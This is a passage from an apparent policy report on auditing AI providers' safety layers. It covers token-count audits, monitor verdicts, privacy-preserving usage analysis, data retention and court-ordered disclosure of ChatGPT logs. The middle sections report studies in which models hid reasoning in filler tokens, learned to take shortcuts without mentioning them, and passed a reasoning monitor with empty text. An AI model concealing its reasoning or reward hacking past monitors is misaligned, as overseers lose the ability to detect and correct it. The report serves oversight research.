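*CoIn* (Sun, Wang et al., 2025) describes a check in which the provider commits to every hidden token. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens, then embeds each block and each token with an embedding model chosen by the auditor. A token's fingerprint is its own embedding together with that of its block. The provider hashes the fingerprints, builds a Merkle tree from the hashes and gives the auditor the root.

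A user who doubts the bill can then pick random positions. For each one, the provider has to supply the fingerprint and the hashes that link it to the root. If the provider billed for 2,624 tokens but the model wrote only 1,000, a random position would have no genuine token 62% of the time.

A dishonest provider could fill those positions with invented tokens, so CoIn also checks relevance. One small neural network scores how well the sampled tokens fit their block, and another scores how well the block fits the answer. By default, the audit starts with 30% of the blocks and 10% of the tokens in each. If the scores are too low, the user picks more blocks until the provider passes or none are left.

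CoIn detected up to 94.7% of inflated token counts, but only when the provider added three fake tokens for every real one. Detection fell to 84.3% when the fake tokens came from the same conversation. When the provider forged only 10% of the tokens, CoIn detected it 40.1% of the time.

The check can also wrongly flag honest providers. The network that compares blocks with answers misclassified 12.1% of genuine cases, partly because real reasoning contains steps that contribute nothing to the answer. Checking more blocks gives an honest provider more chances to pass. If the provider still fails, the protocol requires it to disclose the original text to the user. That would be a serious problem if an outside auditor had started the check and the text contained someone's medical history.

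Even a successful audit reveals some information, because the auditor receives embeddings of about 40% of the blocks and sees some of the tokens, though fewer than 4%. When Sun and colleagues tried to reconstruct blocks from this material with a search system and a language model, they recovered the general meaning but little of the wording. They didn't use a trained inversion model such as Vec2Text, so their result probably understates the risk.

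The Merkle root also fixes only what the provider submitted, which may differ from what the model wrote. CoIn assumes that padding will be less relevant than real reasoning, which may not hold if another language model writes the padding. FlashProve-Next keeps the reasoning hidden while offering a proof that the committed model generated the text. Such a proof would not need CoIn's assumption but would take far more computation.

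### Estimating length with PALACE

PALACE, the system by Wang and colleagues, uses a small language model to predict how many tokens the reasoning took from the prompt and the answer, without embeddings of the reasoning. The researchers trained the model on examples with known lengths, giving it a reward of 1 for an exact prediction and less as the relative error grew. A separate classifier chooses between versions trained for different subjects.

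Using a 1.5-billion-weight model, PALACE predicted the length of hidden reasoning to within 33% for 88% of general questions, 64% of mathematics problems, 58% of programming tasks and 60% of medical questions. If the true length is 2,000 tokens, any estimate between 1,340 and 2,660 falls within that margin, so one estimate can't settle whether a bill for 2,624 tokens is accurate.

Totals over many requests were more accurate, with errors of about 5% to 17% depending on the subject. A large customer could probably detect a provider that doubled all its counts, but not one that added 5%.

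PALACE also depends on the provider to release training examples with their full reasoning. If the provider padded those examples, PALACE's predictions would include the padding. Wang and colleagues tested the method on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained to imitate it, so its accuracy on closed services is unknown.

### A verdict on committed reasoning

Neither method shows whether a safety monitor read the reasoning or what it concluded. None of the systems described so far shows this from start to finish, but an auditor could ask for parts of them to be combined. The design below has no test results to support it.

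Before the day starts, the provider publishes commitments to the main model and to the monitor, including the monitor's instructions and threshold. For each request, it then commits to the complete reasoning R and gives the user a receipt. Using either a zero-knowledge proof or attested hardware, it shows that:

- the committed main model generated R and the answer from the committed prompt,
- the commitment on the receipt contains all of R,
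- the committed monitor, given R, returned the stated verdict.

The first condition takes the most computation to prove, but without it the provider could commit to a harmless substitute text and have the monitor approve that. At Sable's speed of 0.7 picoseconds per weight per token, proving a request as long as the o4-mini example would take about 3.6 minutes for a model that uses 100 billion weights. A monitor with 1 billion weights would add about 2 seconds. If the monitor is a frontier model, which AISI says is typical, proving its verdict could take about as long as proving the main model's work.

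Attested hardware would need much less computation, but the auditor would have to trust it. The main model and the monitor could both run in enclaves that pass the reasoning between them and sign only the verdict.

The receipt should also record when the verdict arrived. OpenAI's monitor runs in parallel with the model, so a truthful "harmful" verdict could come after the agent had sent an email. The provider could list the actions the agent completed before the monitor finished. As with other yes-or-no answers, the auditor must not choose the question, so she must not be allowed to rewrite the monitor's instructions.

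The reasoning text should remain available for investigations. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues treat investigating incidents as part of oversight, along with testing models before release and monitoring them in use. The provider could encrypt the text and split the key with an independent custodian, so that neither could decrypt it alone. They would agree in advance on when to decrypt it, for example after a serious accident or under a court order.

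A commitment can't restore text that the provider has deleted. If an agreement forbids the provider from keeping a customer's data, the customer could store the encrypted reasoning herself. This would help if she wanted an investigation, but not if she were under investigation.

### How much a clean verdict is worth

Even a perfect proof would show only that the monitor flagged nothing in the text, which may not include all of the model's reasoning.

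Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested for hidden reasoning using filler tokens, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. Thirteen models had to answer arithmetic problems immediately, with or without the filler. The filler was the same for every problem, so it contained no information about the answer. It still raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.8% to 57.0% on multi-step arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplication. Several other models gained little or nothing.

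In another test, Opus 4.5 had to multiply two numbers but write "N/A" if the result was odd, so it had to work out whether the result was odd before writing anything. It followed the rule in 33.5% of the relevant cases without filler and 44.5% with it, while its multiplication accuracy stayed the same. A reader would have seen only a list of numbers and an answer. The filler did not help significantly with more complicated rules.

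The tasks are small and artificial, and the researchers don't claim that a model could evade a monitor this way while doing something harmful. In some of their tests on another model, the filler helped even when it had no access to the question, so extra thinking about the question can't fully explain the gain. Ordinary written reasoning still improved accuracy far more than the filler did, so a plan with many steps is more likely to leave written traces than a single yes-or-no decision.

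But that protection is shrinking. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for AISI, reports that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models in the tests was about 6 minutes.

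Protecting the reasoning from copying could also make it less reliable. Baherwani and colleagues rewarded the open model Qwen3-235B for answering correctly while writing reasoning that misled another model. It learned to state the right answer early, add a word such as "wait", and then argue for a wrong one. A provider that trained a model this way to prevent copying by competitors would also mislead its own monitor. An auditor who saw only verdicts might never discover the problem.

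Monitoring activations might reveal some of this unwritten work. In Qwen3-235B, a probe could partly predict the correct answer from the activations at the filler tokens. But a probe can detect information the model never uses. The provider also couldn't safely give an auditor the activations.

### When the verdict becomes a training signal

Training can also teach a model to keep doing something but stop mentioning it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report, describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut means earning the reward without doing the task properly, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. The run wasn't part of the training of any production model.

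Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty is the likely cause.

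Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and 1,260 at the end, an increase in line with the signs in its solutions. A monitor that noticed every shortcut mentioned in the reasoning would have flagged 888 at the start and about 801 at the end. The number it missed would have grown from 112 to about 459, even though the drop in flagged shortcuts would look like a modest improvement.

An audit could create the same pressure. The provider might use the monitor's verdicts as a training penalty, or train several versions and release the one with the fewest flags. A regulator that fined the provider for each flagged trace would encourage both. Baherwani and colleagues saw a simple form of this when they penalized Qwen3-235B during training for certain content in its reasoning. The model learned to pass the monitor by writing empty text, and still answered 96.5% of the questions correctly.

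The provider should therefore keep the verdicts out of training and correct a model by penalising what it does, although this might still change its reasoning indirectly. The auditor would have trouble confirming that the provider had done this. ZKAUDIT can prove how a developer trained a small model, but for a frontier model she would have to rely on the provider's records or staff.

An auditor can at least test whether a monitor that reads the model's hidden reasoning still works. Suppose she writes 1,000 programming tasks with a tempting shortcut, and the code shows that the model took it in 100 of them. If the monitor flags 89 of those cases, the reasoning is still informative. If it flags only 64 out of 100 after the next update, either the monitor has become worse or the model's reasoning reveals fewer of its shortcuts. She needs the model's answers and the monitor's verdicts for this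 test, but not the reasoning.

### Should vetted auditors read the raw text?

A few outsiders already read models' hidden reasoning. *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026) describes the work of Bronson Schoen, a researcher at the safety organisation Apollo Research, who has read the reasoning of frontier models through Apollo's cooperation with companies such as OpenAI. Schoen found that words such as "illusions", "vantage" and "marinade" became unusually common during training. Schoen estimated that these words had roughly their normal English meaning only about a third of the time.

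This is a good argument for giving vetted auditors access. A monitor can return "no problem found" for a trace full of such words, and a proof of that verdict would still be valid. Someone has to see the text to notice that the monitor may not interpret it correctly. A reader can also find kinds of misbehaviour that the monitor's designers didn't anticipate. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) argues more generally that AI developers must not gain capabilities at the expense of outside scrutiny.

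The case for releasing only verdicts rests on privacy, trade secrets and volume. If all 1,000,000 daily requests had as much reasoning as the o4-mini example, they would produce about 2.6 billion tokens a day. Reading them would take more than 16,000 people, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. Human readers can therefore check only a sample of the traffic that verdicts can cover in full.

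The auditor can avoid much of the conflict by reading the reasoning the model produces in response to her own test prompts. These traces contain no user's personal data, which leaves mainly the provider's secrets to protect. A supervised room and a confidentiality agreement can do much to protect them. Reading 300 traces of this length would take her about five working days. For real traffic, she could rely on verdicts and open a trace only under the agreed conditions.

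The weakness of this arrangement is that a model may reason differently when it detects a test. A small, masked sample of reasoning from real use would help show whether it does, with some loss of privacy for the users in the sample. That loss seems acceptable for an agent that can move money or change software, where an unnoticed failure could harm many people. It is harder to justify for a chatbot that answers health questions, because its reasoning is likely to repeat private details and the auditor can learn most of what she needs from the answers.

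## What providers report about their own systems

Until providers offer proofs or attested receipts for their safety layers, the public mostly has to rely on what providers publish about themselves. These publications include studies of how people use their models, figures on misuse, and retention policies, which determine what evidence an auditor could still find.

### How Clio summarises conversations

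Anthropic introduced Clio in December 2024 to study conversations with its model Claude without having people read them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024).

1. A model reads the conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. These answers are called facets. Here, the facet might be "translate a rental contract". The model has instructions to leave out private details.
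2. Clio computes an embedding of each facet and groups similar ones with a standard algorithm called k-means, so the lease joins other requests to translate housing documents.
3. Clio drops groups, or clusters, that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads a sample from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any cluster whose summary still contains private information.
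6. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start from a broad category such as writing and move to narrower ones.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right categories, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, Anthropic's evaluation detected no private information in the final summaries. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so covering the million daily requests in the running example would cost about $490 if each were a separate conversation.

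### Finding abuse and classifier errors

When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to accounts. In one case, Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were generating keywords for search engine spam. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a classifier that checked each one separately would probably not have flagged any of them.

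Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers. A model rated how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so the two measures shared about half their variation.

The disagreements were more informative. The classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, security-related programming questions, and combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

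An outside auditor would want this kind of evidence, but the concern scores came from another Anthropic model, which may share some of the classifiers' blind spots. A missed flag also doesn't prove that harm got through, because the main model may have refused the request.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent and isn't suited to finding rare ones. If ten of a million requests in a day were for weapons advice, a random sample of 250,000 would contain two or three of them, which would probably disappear into a larger cluster.

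### Outside studies with Anthropic Insights

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot that opened it to research groups at Stanford and Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR. Each group wrote its own questions, which Anthropic ran on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The groups received cluster descriptions and counts, but no conversations. The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks to Claude.

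None of the three studies was designed to test the safety layer, and the data excluded business and API customers. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) also reports that the company removed or redacted 1.8% to 3.3% of the clusters it reviewed in each study. Where clusters described misuse, it withheld only the descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards. Publishing those descriptions could help attackers, but an auditor of the safety layer would need to see them.

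The appendix strongly advises against using clusters to measure how common a harm is, and Anthropic recommends fixed categories instead. A model required to find a problem in every conversation will find one. The prompts also favour clear descriptions of harm, so a label can sound worse than most of the conversations it covers. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. The published accuracy figures apply to topics, not to judgments about the model's behaviour.

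Even with fixed categories, rare events are hard to measure. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and put violations of the company's election policies at about 0.002%. If that percentage applies to the whole sample, it amounts to about five conversations. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere between about 0.0006% and 0.005%, even if the model labelled every conversation correctly.

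### Could planted conversations expose users?

Before releasing the pilot data, Anthropic gave it to privacy researchers at Imperial College London, along with $1,000 in Claude credits. They had two weeks to try to identify users and failed. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the cluster's description contained phrases peculiar to that software. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially.

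That audit assumed an attacker who works only from published results. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) considered one who can also plant conversations in the data. They tested the attack on a local copy of Clio, using artificial medical chats mixed with real public ones. An attacker who knew only a target's age, gender and one symptom could extract the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases, with almost no false results. The model that checks summaries for private details missed major leaks. Clio's design assumes that several imperfect filters are unlikely to fail on the same conversation, and this assumption did not hold.

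Anthropic considers such an attack possible but too difficult to be worthwhile. The company reveals the sampling dates only after a study, and planted conversations would have to be selected at random and pass human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's details, and that malicious actors already run large numbers of conversations through Claude.

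Sampling gives individuals some protection. If the provider in the running example drew 250,000 conversations from 30 days of traffic, each conversation in that traffic would have a 1 in 120 chance of selection. An attacker seeking one particular conversation would usually fail, whatever else they planted. The protection is weaker for a user with many revealing conversations, or against an attacker with many targets.

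### What Urania's guarantee costs

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), from Google researchers, adds differential privacy to a simplified version of Clio. This mathematically limits how much any single conversation can affect the output, even if an attacker planted all the others. Urania chooses the cluster centres with a private algorithm and adds noise to the cluster sizes before dropping small clusters. A model then chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the summary receives only the most common keywords and no conversations.

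Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured the share of the simplified Clio's topics that it also covered. Each ε total below is the sum of Urania's ε settings for cluster centres, cluster sizes, keyword counts and the keyword list.

| Privacy setting | Total ε | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | no limit | 90.7% |
| Very low | 17 | 72.3% |
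| Low | 14 | 46.1% |
| Medium | 8 | 27.1% |
| High | 5 | 7.8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the very low setting to 300 at the high one. The lost topics may include ones a safety auditor cares about, but the experiment can't show which kinds of conversation disappeared. A language model preferred Urania's remaining summaries to those from the simplified Clio in 62% to 70% of comparisons, although it gave both systems average scores below 1.4 out of 5.

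Even the "high" setting (ε = 5) isn't very strict, since one conversation can change the probability of a published result by a factor of up to about 148. The guarantee also covers single conversations rather than users, so for someone with 20 conversations in the data, the limit on ε rises to 100, which is practically no guarantee.

Google researchers have since used Urania on real prompts in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a study of image generation and editing. *SHIP* (2026) proposes a newer method and compares it with Urania and other differentially private tools. It leaves out most other tools for summarising conversations because they can't offer differential privacy at every step.

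### Adding noise to 2,000 blocked requests

A single count needs much less noise than a set of topic summaries. Urania uses discrete Laplace noise for its counts, and a provider could use the same noise for its daily total of blocked requests. If each user can contribute at most k requests to the total, the noise takes the whole-number value x with probability

P(x) = (1 − a) / (1 + a) × a^|x|, where a = e^(−ε/k)

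Its standard deviation is √(2a) / (1 − a), or roughly 1.4 × k/ε.

With ε = 1 and k = 1, the published figure has a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the true total is 2,000, the provider would publish exactly 2,000 about 46% of the time and a figure between 1,997 and 2,003 about 97% of the time. With k = 20, the standard deviation rises to about 28, and about 95% of published figures would be between 1,940 and 2,060. An error of 60 is 3% of the total, so the public could still see whether blocks had doubled since last month.

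The same noise hides individual decisions. Suppose someone knows that the classifier blocked exactly 1,999 requests from other people and wants to know whether it also blocked one from Maria. With k = 1, the probability of publishing 2,000 is 46% if her request was blocked and 17% if it wasn't. If they started with even odds, seeing 2,000 would make them 73% sure that it was blocked, and no other published figure could make them more certain either way. With k = 20, they could become at most about 51% sure about a single request. An auditor who holds Maria's receipt faces the same uncertainty, so she can't use the total to check whether the provider counted that decision.

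The limit per user can cause a larger error than the noise. If the 2,000 blocks came from 1,200 users, a limit of one request each would reduce the published total to 1,200, the number of users blocked at least once. Publishing every day also weakens the privacy guarantee. Someone blocked on each of 30 days would have a combined ε of 30, unless the provider set one limit for the whole month.

A provider that had blocked only 500 requests could claim 2,000, add noise, and publish a false total that still met the privacy guarantee. The provider couldn't plausibly blame the noise for the difference, because with k = 20 an honest error of more than 500 would occur less than once in ten billion publications. But an auditor would notice the difference only if she knew the true total. She would need a proof that the total came from the committed log, and the noise would have to come from random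 numbers that the provider couldn't choose.

### Figures without an outside check

To judge a figure about a safety layer, a reader needs to know what it counts, out of how many cases, how often the count is wrong, and who checked it. The table applies these questions to some of Anthropic's figures from this section and earlier ones.

| Published figure | Out of what | What an auditor would need to check it |
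|---|---|---|
| About 0.002% of conversations violated election policies | 250,000 sampled conversations | human labels for a sample, including conversations without a flag |
| Classifiers flagged 0.05% of traffic | production traffic | an outside count of requests and error rates |
| Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% | the company's own tests | fresh harmful and harmless prompts |
| Distillers harvested 90% to 99% less data | the amount they harvested before | an independent estimate of undetected distillation |

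The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), which bases it on early evidence. The range from 90% to 99% covers a tenfold difference in how many answers distillers still collect. If they had previously collected a million, a 90% reduction would leave them 100,000 and a 99% reduction 10,000. Both the earlier and later amounts could also omit distillers whom Anthropic never recognised.

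None of the four figures shows how much harm the safety layer missed. A fall in blocks could result from fewer attacks, a more precise classifier or a broken one. The Imperial College audit tested whether the published data exposed users, not whether the figures were accurate.

### How long the evidence lasts

An auditor can check a past decision only if the provider or the customer still has the record. OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for its API for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or the company needs them to prevent harm. The logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs, which is most of what an auditor would want. A court can also order a provider to preserve data it would otherwise delete.

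Customers can apply for zero data retention, which keeps their content out of these logs, but the arrangement has exceptions:

- OpenAI keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so that people can review them.
- Some features, such as the endpoint for agents, still store data.
- Prompt caching may keep encrypted numbers computed from a prompt for up to 24 hours.
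- OpenAI can withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers, with written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and let people read it.

In June 2026, Anthropic announced in *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* that it would keep data from its most capable models for 30 days on every platform, including for organisations with zero-retention agreements. It then deletes the data unless its automated systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

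Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains that sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each interaction and immediately discarding it isn't enough. Many customers in regulated industries found the retention rule difficult to accept, so in September the company announced a system that can keep the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Automated systems look for signs of serious misuse and alert the customer, without requiring Anthropic employees to review the data. Eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention until the system was ready. Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that the system entered public beta in November.

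OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, Private Safety Processing. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide on enforcement.

These systems reduce what the provider's staff can see, but they make an outside audit harder. The auditor has to ask each customer for the records, and a customer who misused the model could alter or delete them first. The provider could make such changes detectable by signing a Merkle root of each day's records when it creates them. Customers also have to trust the provider's automated systems, which must process readable text even if the stored copy is encrypted. Attested hardware, as in the private inference services described earlier, could give customers some evidence of what those systems do.

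The exception for flagged content also limits what an auditor can measure. Suppose the provider in the running example deletes everything after 30 days except the 2,000 requests it blocked each day. An auditor who arrives later can still read those and estimate how many blocks were wrong. She can't estimate how much harm the classifier missed, because any harmful requests it allowed were among the 998,000 a day that the provider deleted. To measure both kinds of error, the provider would also have to keep a small random sample of allowed requests, under rules that users knew about in advance.

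### Project Lily

Retention policies don't necessarily tell users who may read their conversations. In September 2026, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, on the news site 404 Media, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations under the name Project Lily. The report drew on leaked documents and real prompts. The contractors rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies, for example to make it less sycophantic, and sometimes read whole conversations, including sensitive personal information. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor analysing their chats.

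OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reports that the company uses a model called Privacy Filter, which OpenAI says can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context. Reviewers don't see usernames, but they can see a summary of the user's "memories", which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and roughly where they live. The re-identification studies described earlier relied on this kind of background detail.

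404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. The company didn't answer before publication and afterwards pointed to a help page. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Project Lily* that nobody had hacked anything and no access control had failed, since human rating is a standard part of training language models. People were surprised by the size of the programme and its use of real chats.

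Anthropic and Google also use human reviewers. Anthropic confirmed that people review conversations to improve its models, but only those of users who have opted in, and said that it removes account identifiers before the review. Google's Gemini displays a notice that people review some saved chats.

An accurate privacy statement can still mislead users who don't know what it covers. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* states that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations. This applies to research on broad usage patterns, but in a safety investigation, authorised staff can manually review conversations that Anthropic's systems have flagged.

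Project Lily weakens one argument against audits, though it wasn't an audit itself. A provider that lets contractors read conversations to improve its product can't easily cite users' expectation of privacy to stop an auditor from reading 300 randomly chosen conversations under stricter access rules. If 200 contractors each read 50 conversations a day, they would read 10,000 a day, far more than the auditor would. The provider should tell users about both kinds of review.

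## Court orders, regulators and contracted auditors

A court can order a provider to hand over records that the provider could refuse to show an auditor. In a copyright case in New York, newspapers obtained 20 million ChatGPT conversations over OpenAI's objections. The two sides argued over how much of other people's text an outsider has to see to check a company's account of its own system. The same question comes up in every audit, though nobody in this case was auditing a safety layer.

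### An order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news organisations have since joined. The newspapers say the companies used millions of articles to build products that now compete with them (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). OpenAI's defence is fair use, the American doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted works without permission. To test both arguments, the newspapers wanted to see what ChatGPT had written for its users.

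In May 2024 they asked for the chat logs related to their content. OpenAI (2025) says in a court memorandum that it compresses old conversations for storage, leaving only a little metadata, such as the date, readable. It says that searching them for every mention of the Times would have meant decompressing billions of conversations.

Meanwhile, OpenAI kept deleting chats when users asked it to. The newspapers raised this in January 2025 with Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case. Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would. Wang then ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if the user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement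 Litigation*, 2025). District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place in June, according to Law360's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20M User Logs, Judge Orders* (2025). OpenAI writes in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it fought the order and eventually restored users' control over their chats.

Deleting a chat therefore protected a user only if they did it early enough. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025), Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data, and that it shouldn't keep data longer than necessary. If every provider followed this advice, auditors would also lose their evidence.

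### The fight over 20 million conversations

A week after the preservation order, the newspapers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered up to 20 million. The newspapers asked the court for 120 million but later accepted 20 million, and in August they chose nearly that many conversations from a list of metadata. OpenAI began decompressing them and removing names, contact details and identifying numbers.

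OpenAI expected to search the sample and hand over the relevant conversations. But in October the newspapers demanded all of it and accused OpenAI of going back on an agreement, which OpenAI denies having made.

On 7 November 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang granted the newspapers' request, whether or not there had been an agreement. In Wang's view, OpenAI had failed to explain why it was not enough to remove the identifying details and rely on the court's protective order, which limits who may see the evidence. Wang also cited *Concord v. Anthropic*, in which music publishers had obtained an entire sample of 5 million records.

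OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider. It argued that Anthropic had volunteered its sample, so the court in that case never weighed the users' privacy. It also pointed out that a conversation about someone's immigration status or trading strategy is still private after the name is removed. In 2006, AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two Times reporters identified one of them. The Times had also kept its own staff's chat logs out of the case by citing the sensitive material in them.

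The newspapers' lawyers called the privacy argument a pretext. In their letter to the court, News Plaintiffs' *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), they wrote that they had already waited about 90 days for OpenAI to anonymise the data. They also wrote that OpenAI could restrict the logs to attorneys' eyes only, and that they would examine them in a secure environment. They added that OpenAI's law firm also represented Anthropic in *Concord*, which OpenAI's counsel had earlier called the "most pertinent and relevant" case.

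Wang turned OpenAI down on 3 December because conversations that reproduced articles were relevant to the newspapers' claims, and the others were relevant to OpenAI's defence, which relies partly on how many people use ChatGPT for unrelated things. OpenAI had already taken the matter to Stein on 24 November, and it updated its objection a week after Wang's refusal. OpenAI relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, in which an appeals court had overturned an order to disclose thousands of wiretapped conversations without first limiting them to the relevant ones.

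Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that they were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". That standard is lenient, so Stein didn't have to decide whether he would have issued the same orders. According to the National Law Review, he distinguished the wiretap case because ChatGPT's users had submitted their communications voluntarily. That reasoning would apply to nearly anything a person types into a chatbot.

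Ten days later, Wang complained that OpenAI had removed too much. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says*, report that the company had to redo the redactions quickly and remove less. The earlier studies of masked transcripts show why a company might remove more than necessary, but heavy masking may hide whether the model copied an article or whether a filter made the right decision.

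In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), these dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. Logs from after the filter's introduction would understate how often the model had copied text before. An auditor measuring a filter's effect also needs to compare logs from before and after its introduction, and therefore needs a reliable record of when each version went live.

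OpenAI says it has complied with the order for the 20 million conversations and has restricted the Times's ability to copy or print irrelevant ones. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the main dispute was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling in early November 2026. That ruling could settle some or all of the case without a trial. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works.

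### Would a search have been enough?

OpenAI had proposed a narrower method. It would use search terms and n-gram matching, which finds runs of consecutive words that a conversation shares with an article, to look for conversations connected with the newspapers' work. For everything else, classifiers would count the kinds of use without anyone reading the text. Both sides had already used these techniques elsewhere in the case.

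OpenAI says the newspapers and their expert estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of the 20 million conversations, or 200 to 1,200, were specifically relevant. The newspapers deny conceding that the rest were irrelevant.

The sample had to be so large because these rates are so low. If 0.001% of conversations contain copied text, a random sample of 20 million would contain about 200 of them, and the resulting estimate would usually be within 14% of the true rate. With 1.4 billion conversations, that margin would fall below 2%. A sample of 300, which is enough to catch a provider that skips its classifier on 1% of requests, would almost certainly contain no copied text.

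But 20 million conversations are too many to read. At one minute each, a lawyer working 2,000 hours a year would need 167 years. The newspapers too would have to search the sample rather than read it all, so the practical question was who would control the search.

Gathering evidence on fair use requires far fewer conversations because the disputed uses are common. The newspapers cite OpenAI research suggesting that 14% to 24% of users look for information about people, current events, products and recipes. A random sample of 2,000 conversations would be enough to estimate a 14% share to within about 1.5 percentage points. It would expose one conversation for every 10,000 that the court ordered OpenAI to produce.

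But n-gram matching misses answers that paraphrase an article closely enough to replace it, and it flags users who paste in an article to ask about it. The newspapers also objected that agreeing on search terms would reveal their lawyers' work. An enclave like the one in Attestable Audits could help address this. The newspapers would upload their articles and search program in encrypted form, OpenAI would upload the logs, and the enclave would release only the matches and a small random sample. This would probably have met most of the newspapers' need, but Schnabl and colleagues tested their system on benchmark questions, not on millions of stored chats.

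The newspapers would still have had to trust OpenAI to load the right logs, and by July 2026 they distrusted it enough to ask for sanctions. They alleged that OpenAI had spent two years hiding its ability to search its training data and output logs. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026) quotes their claim that this ability came to light only when an OpenAI witness testified for a second time. The public version of the motion blacks out what the witness admitted. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false".

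A commitment to the full set of logs, made before the dispute, would have settled part of this argument by showing whether OpenAI later changed or removed records. It would not have shown how easily the company could search them.

An American court doesn't have to choose a narrower method just because one exists. *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* reports Stein's view that OpenAI had cited no case law requiring the least burdensome option, and that Wang didn't have to explain explicitly why she rejected the search proposal. A provider that hopes to offer proofs instead of text should therefore have them working before it is sued.

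### Tumbler Ridge

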